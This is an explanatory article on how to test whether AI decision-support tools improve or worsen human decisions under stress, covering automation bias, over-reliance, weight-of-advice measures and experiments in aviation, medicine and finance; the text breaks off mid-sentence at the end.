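# Testing how AI decision-support tools change human judgement under stress

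## Why the user has to be tested as well as the tool

A decision-support tool is a computer system that gives a person an estimate, a warning or a recommendation but leaves that person to make the decision and take responsibility for it. Radiologists use software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and lenders use software that scores how likely an applicant is to default. Organisations often count on the user to notice when the software is wrong. An experiment can measure whether users do notice, and whether they still notice when they are rushed, frightened or losing money, but it has to be a different experiment from the one that measures the tool.

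Each morning, a risk officer at an investment fund decides whether a bond portfolio is likely to lose more than its $10 million limit over the next ten trading days. If she thinks it is, she orders the traders to sell part of it. One morning she expects a loss of $8 million from her own reading of the market, but a new tool forecasts $14 million. An evaluator can test the tool by comparing its forecast with the portfolio's actual loss. To test the officer, the evaluator has to find out what she would have decided without the forecast and whether seeing it made her decision better or worse.

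### The judge and the adviser

Psychologists have a standard setup for studying such decisions, the judge-advisor system, which goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). Unlike in a committee, one participant, the judge, makes the final decision alone. The adviser offers an opinion, which the judge may adopt, combine with her own or ignore. The adviser may be a person, but in many recent studies it is software.

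In a trial, the person being tested usually answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their own confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted so that the experimenters could tell who had read the explanation. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again. The first answer is the baseline judgement, which is what the person decides, or would decide, on the same case without the AI's advice. Experimenters can compare it with the final answer to calculate reliance, the observable use of the advice in a decision.

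*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants followed the same steps for eight financial decisions, but sometimes saw only the words "No advice available" instead of advice. The experimenters wanted to see how this affected people's use of later advice, but the trials without advice can also serve as a control. People sometimes change an answer just because they get a second look at the question, and a tester who has only advised trials will attribute all those changes to the adviser.

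### What the tool's accuracy leaves out

Suppose the vendor has shown that the tool correctly predicts whether the loss will break the limit in 85% of cases, and that the officer alone is right in 70%. (All the officer's figures are hypothetical.) We can't tell from these two numbers how accurate she will be when she uses the tool.

The missing information concerns the cases where the two disagree. Sometimes she is wrong and the tool is right, and she gains by switching. Sometimes she is right and the tool is wrong, and she loses by switching. *Beyond AI Advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of the pair on yes-or-no questions:

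$$\pi = p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-\text{FAR}) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,\text{HR}$$

Here $p_H$ is the person's accuracy alone and $p_{AI}$ the tool's. HR, the hit rate, is how often she takes the advice when it is right and she is wrong. FAR, the false alarm rate, is how often she takes it when it is wrong and she is right. The first term covers cases where both are right, the second those where she rightly holds out, and the third those where the tool rescues her. With 70% and 85% in the formula, four officers of equal skill get very different results from one tool:

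| How the officer uses the advice | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells good advice from bad fairly well | 90% | 20% | 90.9% |
| Follows nearly all of it | 90% | 90% | 83.5% |
| Follows half of it, at random | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Resists good advice, gives in to bad | 20% | 60% | 68.8% |

The last officer would do better without the tool. Subtracting $p_H$ from the formula shows that advice helps only if $(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,\text{HR}$ is larger than $p_H(1-p_{AI})\,\text{FAR}$. The tool has a chance to correct her in 25.5% of cases and a chance to mislead her in 10.5%, but she can still lose that advantage if she follows wrong advice too often and correct advice too rarely.

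Improving the tool does not guarantee better decisions either. If the vendor raises the tool's accuracy to 92% and the first officer is impressed and starts to follow nearly all of its advice, the pair's accuracy falls from 90.9% to 89.8%.

The formula multiplies the two accuracies, which treats the officer's mistakes and the tool's as unrelated. This is a weakness in finance, where a sudden change in the market may well cause both to err at once. The officer will then catch fewer of the tool's errors than the formula predicts. In any case, the hit rate and the false alarm rate depend on the person and the working conditions, so testing the software alone can't measure them.

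### The comparisons a test needs

Scoring a decision requires a correct answer to compare it with, which researchers call the ground truth. The officer's decision could be scored by whether the portfolio lost more than $10 million, but that outcome depends partly on luck. If the evidence supports a one-in-ten chance of a loss that large, holding may be a sound decision, even though it will look like a blunder one time in ten. To limit the effect of luck, a tester can average over many past cases or write cases in which the evidence on the screen is enough to determine the correct answer.

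The test then needs three comparisons: the person alone, the tool alone, and the person with the tool. To learn anything about stress it needs all three twice, once in calm conditions and once in stressed ones. Results for the officer might look like this:

| | Officer alone | Tool alone | Officer with tool | Gain from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market | 70% | 85% | 80% | 10 points |
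| Falling market | 60% | 70% | 62% | 2 points |

The officer's accuracy with the tool dropped by 18 points, but it would have dropped by 10 without the tool. Someone who saw only the "officer with tool" column might well blame the software for the whole drop. The other 8 points are lost benefit from the advice, and part of that loss came from the tool's forecasts getting worse. To separate the effect of worse forecasts from the effect of pressure on the officer, the tester can show equally accurate forecasts in both conditions and change only the pressure.

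The "tool alone" column is easy to leave out, and its results are often uncomfortable. In both rows the officer does better with the tool than without it, but the pair does worse than the tool alone. A fund that keeps her in the process to raise accuracy is therefore lowering it. She might still be worth keeping if she stops the rare forecast that would ruin the fund, but an average would not show that, and the test would have to include such cases.

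One of the two ways to fill the cells is a between-person design, in which the tester assigns people at random to different conditions, and those who work without the advice form the control group. Because assignment is random, a difference between large groups is good evidence of what the advice did. *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which 831 participants worked with or without AI advice and at one of two levels of stakes. Advice cut the share of answers in which people withheld judgement by about 16 percentage points. The stakes shifted that effect by 3.4 points, an amount that chance could easily produce (p = 0.31). Stakes could still make a difference, because given the margin of error, the true shift could be as large as ten points.

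In a within-person design, each participant works both with and without the tool. This design needs fewer people because differences in skill between them cancel out, but practice and fatigue carry over from one condition to the next, and participants can't judge a case afresh once they have seen the tool's advice on it. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study that measured 40 clinicians' accuracy on knee scans with and without an AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

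The judge-advisor system is a within-person design that collects both answers, one before the advice and one after, on a single case. This is efficient, but asking for a first answer makes the officer study the portfolio before the forecast appears. At work, the forecast may already be on her screen when she sits down, and she may never study the portfolio. Only a comparison with people who have no tool will show what is lost when she skips that step, and the early research on automation made that comparison.

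### Control rooms and cockpits

The worry that a helpful machine leaves its user less able to cope without it is much older than AI advice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process control, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that engineers who consider the human operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate." These tasks are an odd assortment, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

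Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it in an emergency are both harder than they look. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may no longer be an expert when an emergency comes, and an emergency calls for more skill than an ordinary day. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information. Monitoring is hard because people lose focus. Laboratory studies had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good standard for checking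 its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task." Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because operators get so little practice with them.

The risk officer fits the description closely. In a year of quiet markets, the forecast and her own reading agree, so she gets no practice in overruling it. When it fails, prices may be falling and she may have only minutes to act. But Bainbridge's argument rested on scattered evidence and mostly concerned machines that act by themselves, whereas a loss forecast has no effect until the officer acts. Experiments were needed to find out whether the same problem arises with advice.

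Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran such experiments, set in cockpits, in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one with a proper control group. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, but that the gauges and the map, which stayed on screen throughout, were always right.

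Across the flights there were 100 events. The aid gave correct prompts on 88, no prompt on six and a wrong directive on six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events without a prompt, while students without the aid missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the reported mean works out at 59%.) The scoring was equally lenient for both groups, since any button press counted as noticing the event. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. There is no control group for this second result because students without the aid received no directives.

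The aid still helped. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid alone would have scored 88, so the students using it beat it by less than one event. By subtraction, they corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures but failed to respond correctly to about five of its 88 correct prompts, so their errors nearly cancelled out their corrections. The aid did not make the task feel easier, and the two groups did equally well with the joystick.

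A second experiment in the same report compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using the aid. Having a second person help monitor made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each directive or training people that they must check. Only explicit teaching about the two errors helped. It lowered the average number of wrong directives followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of missed events.

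Professional pilots have also relied too heavily on automated aids, as the students did at a desk with nothing at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone is not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, also found that pilots tended to remember cues that had never appeared. The students relied on their aid instead of looking for themselves even though they underestimated it, thinking on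 average that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Asking the risk officer how carefully she checks the forecast would therefore reveal little about what she does when it is wrong.

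## Over-reliance, automation bias and the ideas confused with them

Suppose the forecast of a $14 million loss is wrong and the risk officer sells. The tester sees only a decision that matches bad advice. The officer may have trusted the tool too much, stopped studying the market once the forecast appeared, or decided to sell before she saw it. Researchers have separate terms for these possibilities but often use them loosely, so they may report "automation bias" in two experiments that measured different things.

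### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust, unlike reliance, is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things from another party. The officer can trust the forecast but ignore it because her employer requires an independent analysis, or distrust it but follow it because she has eleven more portfolios to get through before the market opens. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of decisions when measuring reliance.

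Over-reliance means accepting advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that one should have accepted. Some researchers call them misuse and disuse, terms that Ibrahim and colleagues trace to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. In both definitions, "should" can be judged by how the advice turned out, or by what the person knew or could have found out at the time. Experimenters usually use the first standard because they know which advice is wrong. The second is fairer to the person but much harder to apply.

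### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, they follow the cues as a rule of thumb instead of carefully seeking and processing information themselves.

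The definition covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong cue, as when the officer sells because of a false alarm. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the tool did not flag it, as when the forecast looks harmless while a company whose bonds the fund holds is heading towards default. An experimenter who plants only wrong recommendations will not observe errors of omission. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) separated the two kinds in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

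Other writers define the bias differently, which can change what a result shows. Macnamara (2026) defines it as favouring information from an automated system over information from a human expert, even when the automated information is less accurate. Testing for that requires a human adviser as a comparison. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that made this comparison with numeric predictions about teachers. Participants in all three were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, and in the third, civil servants were less likely to. These results are evidence against automation bias by Macnamara's definition but inconclusive by Mosier's, because people may stop looking for evidence whenever any adviser gives them an answer. A fund deciding whether to replace a human analyst with software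 needs Macnamara's comparison, while a fund that already has the software needs to know whether its officer still looks at the market.

Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that has usually worked. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an imperfect tool's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Complacency grows with a tool's track record, whereas automation bias, in which a cue replaces a person's own search, can occur the first time someone uses the tool. The two are hard to tell apart in errors of omission, since an officer who misses a coming default has both failed to monitor the tool and relied on its forecast instead of searching. For this reason, Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis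 with a systematic review, treats errors of commission as the clearer sign of automation bias. She also reports that people sometimes perform better with a less reliable system because they keep watching it, which fits complacency well.

Some of the literature uses "reliance" more narrowly. In a 2006 paper by Dixon, for example, it means only what people do while the system signals that all is well, and "compliance" means what they do when it calls for action. Here, "reliance" covers both.

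Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand. If the officer would have estimated a loss of $8 million but says $11 million after seeing the forecast of $14 million, anchoring may be the reason, or she may have sensibly averaged the two estimates. An experimenter can separate these explanations by showing people a number they know is random. They have no good reason to use it, so if their estimates still move towards it, they are anchoring. This can happen even to people who keep looking for evidence, so an officer can do her full morning's analysis and still end up too close to the forecast.

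### Rejecting good advice

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute under-reliance to overconfidence in one's own ability, distrust after earlier errors and the difficulty of seeing how a tool reached its answer. Algorithm aversion is narrower. In the strict sense, it means rejecting advice from software that one would have accepted from a human. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies find such aversion and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. This is compatible with the research on automation bias, since the same officer might dismiss a forecast that conflicts with her professional judgement and, on a quiet morning, fail to notice what the forecast has left out.

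Suppose the forecast correctly predicts a loss above the limit and she rejects it because it was wrong last month. This is under-reliance, because one bad month is a poor reason to dismiss a tool with a long record. It is algorithm aversion only if she would have forgiven a human analyst the same mistake. If she overrates her own reading of the market, she would have overruled the analyst too.

Now suppose she rejects the forecast for the same bad reason and it happens to be wrong. A tester who scores only decisions will credit her with catching an error. To find out whether she caught it or got lucky, the tester has to record what she examined before she decided. *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring, measured automation bias this way, by how much people checked.

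### When accepting wrong advice shows bias

The inference from "she accepted wrong advice" to "she is biased" needs five premises:

1. The advice was wrong.
2. Her final decision agreed with it.
3. Without the advice, she would have decided correctly.
4. Evidence against the advice was within her reach, and she was able to recognise it.
5. She failed to use that evidence because the tool's cue took the place of her own search or judgement.

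The first two are easy to record, but they establish only that the person and the tool made the same mistake. An officer who had already decided to sell meets both, and a simple scoring scheme would count her as over-reliant even though the forecast did not change her decision. Goddard therefore considers the clearest measure of automation bias to be negative consultations, in which a person switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Even this measure can miss an effect, since the officer who was about to sell might have reconsidered if the forecast had not agreed with her. Only a control group without the tool would reveal this effect.

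The main dispute is over premise four. Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time, the officer alone is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 mornings of yes-or-no decisions, they will disagree on 320, and the tool will be right on 285 of those. If she can't tell the good forecasts from the bad ones, she does best to follow the tool every time. She will then accept all 50 of its wrong forecasts, including 35 on which her own reading was correct. A tester who looked only at those 35 mornings would see her give up a correct reading for a wrong forecast every time, even though following the tool raised her accuracy over all 1,000 mornings from 70% to 95%.

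This is the rational-reliance objection. When she meets one of the tool's five errors in a hundred, she doesn't know it is an error, so it seems wrong to call her biased for relying on a tool that is usually right. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly cite models of reliance in which a person weighs how likely the tool is to be right, how likely she is to be right herself, and what is at stake.

But she usually knows more than the tool's average accuracy. For example, a line on her screen may show that the forecast uses Friday's prices, when the market fell sharply on Monday. The 95% figure is then little guide to this forecast, and the relevant figure is how often the tool is right when its prices are out of date. If she ignores the line and follows the forecast, she has failed to use evidence in front of her, and the tool's good record doesn't excuse that. Skitka's students also had accurate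 gauges in view throughout. The radiologists in a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* had the image in front of them, yet even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the software's suggestion was wrong.

Defenders of rational reliance can answer that checking takes time. If a full check of one forecast takes ten minutes, checking 100 forecasts takes almost 17 hours and catches at most five errors, which is more than three hours of work per error. That is worthwhile if each error could push the fund past a $10 million limit, but not if each costs a few hundred dollars. The objection is therefore strong when the evidence took a long time to get or the stakes were small, and weak when a glance would have exposed the error. An experiment that gives participants wrong advice and no practical way to detect it can measure how much harm the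 advice does, but it can't show that anyone was biased.

Definitions differ on how much information a person is expected to look for. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, counts an error of commission only when a clinician follows incorrect advice "despite possessing contradictory clinical information". That would exclude an officer who never opened the price file, although Mosier's definition was written for cases like hers, in which the forecast replaced the search for information altogether.

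Experimenters test the fifth premise least often. Someone may find the contrary evidence, think it over and misjudge it, which is an ordinary mistake she could have made with any adviser.

### How large the effect is without added stress

Goddard began with 13,821 papers and kept 74. Four of them recorded people's answers before and after they used a computer system. Negative consultations occurred in 6% of cases in Friedman (1999), 7% in Westbrook (2005), 8% (21 of 272) in Berner (2003) and 11% in McKibbon (2006). McKibbon's physicians chose their own electronic reference sources, so the highest figure comes from people looking things up rather than receiving a recommendation.

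These percentages look small partly because they are shares of all cases, including those in which the person had no correct answer to lose. In Westbrook's study, only 29% of the clinicians' first answers were correct. If they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 7% of all cases, they lost about a quarter of their correct answers. They still gained far more correct answers than they lost, since 50% of their final answers were correct. Friedman likewise found twice as many switches to the correct diagnosis (12%) as away from it. None of the four studies controlled for people who change their minds on a second look, so Goddard excluded these studies from her meta-analysis.

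The meta-analysis pooled the results of four trials with control groups. In three of them, by Hillson, Tsai and Southern, doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a wrong computer interpretation. In the fourth, by Sowan, nurses looked for medication errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders, so the control group had a different kind of order rather than no advice.

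| Trial | Errors with the faulty computer output | Errors in the control group | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson (1995) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai (2003) | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Sowan (2006) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| Southern (2009) | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

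Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, based on the pooled risk ratio (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In the raw totals, the rise was about 12 percentage points. People without the faulty output made the same errors 42% of the time, so more than three-quarters of the errors in the advised groups would probably have happened anyway. A tester who counted only agreement with wrong advice would have attributed all of those errors to the computer. The extra errors could still be serious. In Southern's trial, 17 of the 56 residents who saw the wrong reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with five of the 49 who did not see it.

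In a later review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) challenged the prevailing view that automation bias is a problem of multitasking. They found it in single tasks too, typically in diagnosis, where advice is hard to check. They also found that few studies had tested statistically whether the bias was greater than in a control condition. The evidence in both reviews predates language models, which can support a wrong answer with fluent argument.

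In 2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this newer kind of advice. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the experimenters had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, trained doctors were supposed to be able to identify these errors, so the trial partly meets the fourth premise. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports.

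Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given correct advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group given planted errors, compared with 90.5% in the group given correct advice.

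The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but its control group received correct advice, and no group worked without any. The gap therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the whole gap came from the other three, where it would have been about 28 points, or roughly 85% against 57%. If physicians working alone would have scored 70% on those three cases, 15 of the 28 points are lost help and 13 are harm. If they would have scored 57% alone, the wrong advice did no harm. A third group without advice would have shown how much of the gap was due to each.

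*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, bears on the rational-reliance objection. Both groups saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Part of the problem may be that physicians can't tell which recommendations to doubt. But the traffic light is itself an automated cue, and physicians may simply have followed it instead of ChatGPT.

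In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether a wound showed maceration, a softening of the skin caused by moisture. Participants first worked without advice, then with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong. Across 1,338 decisions, the odds of a correct answer were ten times as high when the recommendation was correct as when it was wrong. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a correct answer was not ten times as likely. If people were right half the time with wrong advice, for example, ten times the odds would mean they were right 91% of the time with correct advice.

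Correct advice had a larger odds ratio than any characteristic of the person, including strong performance without the AI (2.44) and long experience (1.89). Trust in AI had no significant effect on accuracy. Introducing the AI had a mixed overall effect compared with the baseline, because correct recommendations raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it.

How much bias such a result shows depends partly on what the experimenters told participants. Kücking's *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* describes a similar wound experiment in which participants knew they would see recommendations but had not been told that these could be wrong. A nurse with no reason to expect errors has little reason to look for them, so her acceptance of a bad recommendation is weaker evidence of bias than the same response from Skitka's students, who had been explicitly warned.

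## Measuring how far advice moves a decision

Before judging whether the risk officer relied too heavily on a forecast, a tester has to measure how far it moved her decision. Measures of influence capture only this movement, so an officer who moves halfway towards a forecast gets the same score whether the forecast is right or badly wrong. Telling those cases apart requires separate measures based on a known correct answer. But measures of influence work even where no correct answer exists, as when someone chooses a pension portfolio.

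### Weight of advice

Suppose the officer estimates that the portfolio will lose 4% of its value. The tool forecasts 10%, and she changes her estimate to 7%. She has moved three of the six percentage points between her first estimate and the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.5:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{F - I}{A - I} = \frac{7 - 4}{10 - 4} = 0.5$$

Here $I$ is her initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is her final estimate. A score of 0 means she kept her initial estimate, and a score of 1 means she adopted the forecast. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* credits the measure to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer. The measure suits tasks such as estimating calories or the distances between cities, where people can adjust their answers by degrees.

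Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) review this measure in *Stuck on Suggestions*, an experiment with pathologists, and note that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice. Moving 50% would generally be reasonable if the adviser means well and the advice is independent of the person's own estimate. That benchmark makes most sense when the person and the adviser are about equally accurate. An officer whose tool is much more accurate than they are should move further.

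The same average weight can come from very different behaviour. Himmelstein (2022) describes people as declining the advice (a weight of 0), adopting it (1) or compromising. Ten officers who all go halfway have an average weight of 0.5, and so does a group of ten in which five ignore the forecast and five copy it. If the forecast is badly wrong, five people in the second group adopt the full error, so a tester should look at the whole distribution of weights.

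The table shows how three versions of the measure score different final estimates when the first estimate is 4% and the advice is 10%.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Clipped to 0–1 | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (moves away) | −0.17 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 4% (does not move) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7% (goes halfway) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8.8% (stops short) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10% (adopts the advice) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
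| 12% (overshoots) | 1.33 | 1 | 0.8 |

The basic ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It is also unstable when the two are close. If the officer first estimates 9.8%, sees a forecast of 10% and settles on 9.4% after rechecking one bond, her weight of advice is −2. If it was 0.5 on each of nine other mornings, this one result lowers her average from 0.5 to 0.25.

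Researchers often clip values outside the range, recording anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. This can make advice appear to have influence when it had none. Suppose the officer ignores the forecast but her second estimate varies anyway, giving weights of −0.2 on half of the mornings and 0.2 on the other half. Her true average is 0, but after clipping it is 0.1. Clipping also hides overreaction. A frightened officer who sees a forecast of 10% and jumps to 12% gets the same score as one who calmly adopts the forecast, although a stress test should distinguish between them.

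Clipping can affect the result far less than the method used to calculate the average weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play a city manager who forecasts quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. Clipping changed the average weights by no more than 0.02. But advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI had a weight of 0.38 when they calculated a ratio for each round and averaged the ratios, and 0.65 when they fitted a single weight to all the same rounds by regression.

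The gap arises because the regression weights each round by the square of the distance between the advice and the first estimate. Suppose the officer moves 20% of the way when the forecast is two points from her estimate and 70% of the way when it is ten points away. The plain average is 0.45, but the regression weight is (4 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.7) / 104, or 0.68. In the experiment, the city's AI had the highest weight of the three advisers by regression but the lowest by averaged ratios, where a human expert came first at 0.44. The differences between advisers were small enough to be due to chance under either method, but a tester who picks a method after seeing the results could report whichever order looks better.

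Distance is a particular problem in a test of stress, because a falling market may push the forecast further from the officer's first estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes earlier experiments in which people gave less weight to more distant advice. Himmelstein summarises an experiment on distances between European capitals in which people discounted advice that was either very close to their own estimate or very far from it. Liu and Sinchaisri's two averages instead imply more movement where the gap was large. Under any of these patterns, the officer's average weight on advice could change in a falling market simply because the gaps are wider. The tester can prevent this by keeping the distance between first estimate and advice the same in calm and stressed conditions.

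### The normalised version and regression

A second formula, which Rosbach and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by Lee and others, keeps every score between 0 and 1 without clipping:

$$\text{Normalised weight} = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

The vertical bars keep the size of each difference but remove its direction. In the table, final estimates of 8.8% (4.8 / (1.2 + 4.8)) and 12% (8 / (2 + 8)) both score 0.8, although one officer stopped short of the forecast and the other went past it. An officer who moves away from the advice, to 3%, gets a small positive score, as if she had moved slightly towards it.

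The formula also works poorly when the first estimate equals the advice. If the officer then changes her estimate, the two distances in the denominator are equal and she scores 0.5, no matter how far or in which direction she moved. If she keeps her estimate, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and Rosbach and colleagues excluded such cases.

Regression avoids dividing by the gap in each case. Rearranging the definition of weight of advice gives $F = (1 - w)I + wA$, and the tester finds the value of $w$ that best fits many decisions at once. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) recommends a form of regression that estimates a typical weight and lets the weight differ from person to person. Regression has trouble when the person and the tool draw on the same information. If the officer and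 the tool use the same prices, their estimates rise and fall together, and the tester may not be able to tell whether her final estimate follows her initial one or the tool's.

None of these methods separates the effect of the advice from that of a second look at the portfolio.

### Agreement and switching

When a decision has only two options, such as selling or holding, the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. A high rate does not prove that the advice influenced the decisions. If an officer is right on 70% of mornings and a tool is right on 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 59.5% of mornings and both wrong on 4.5%. They will therefore agree 64% of the time even if she never looks at the tool. If both were right 95% of the time, they would agree on more than 90% of mornings.

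The switch rate comes closer to measuring influence because it takes the participant's first answer into account. *More Isn't Always Better* defines it as the share of cases in which participants changed their first answer to match the AI's. If the officer and the tool disagree on 36 mornings out of 100 and she switches to the tool's answer on nine of them, her agreement rate is 73% but her switch rate is 9%. Some researchers would instead divide by the 36 disagreements and report 25%. Their measure is better for comparing conditions, since it does not fall merely because the tool and the officer disagree less often.

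Switching is still a coarse measure. With a limit of $10 million, an officer whose estimate rises from $8 million to $9.9 million still holds, while one whose estimate rises from $9.9 million to $10.1 million sells. The advice moved the first officer's estimate almost ten times as far, but only the second officer's decision counts as a switch. Where possible, the tester should record each officer's estimate and confidence as well as the decision.

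### Randomising what the advice says

A tester can separate the effect of the advice from everything else by assigning its content at random. Suppose half of a group of officers see a forecast of 6% for a portfolio and the other half see 12% for the same portfolio. If their final estimates average 6.5% and 8.9%, a six-point difference in the forecasts has produced a 2.4-point difference in the decisions. The pass-through, the share of the difference in advice that reaches the decisions, is then 40%. Changes that officers would have made anyway on a second look occur in both groups and cancel out. Officers do not need to give an estimate before seeing the forecast, so they can work with it on the screen from the start, as they would at the office.

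Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bore the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility. They then saw an AI-recommended portfolio and could revise their own. They received a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won, based on a simulation of how their final portfolio would grow, so the risk they took had small but real financial consequences.

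The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two fixed recommendations. The aggressive one, from GPT-4 Turbo, put half the money into two high-risk products. The conservative one, from GPT-4o, put 10% into those two and 40% into the two safest. The experiment compares these two portfolios rather than the models in general. Participants knew an AI had made the recommendation but not which model. Half the participants also saw a short rationale, which had no detectable effect on pass-through.

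With eleven products, "how far someone moved" needs a definition. Choi and colleagues drew a line from the conservative portfolio $r^C$ to the aggressive portfolio $r^A$ and located each participant's portfolio $p$ along it:

$$a(p) = \frac{(r^A - r^C)\cdot(p - r^C)}{\lVert r^A - r^C\rVert^2}$$

The conservative portfolio scores 0 and the aggressive one scores 1. If someone holds the conservative portfolio but shifts ten percentage points from the safest product into the one the aggressive portfolio favours most, they score 0.26. Changes unrelated to the difference between the recommendations do not affect the score.

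After adjustment for their first choices, participants who saw the aggressive recommendation finished 0.368 further along the line than those who saw the conservative one (95% confidence interval 0.303 to 0.433). About 37% of the difference in advice therefore passed through to the final portfolios. The effect also appears in the amount of risk that people took:

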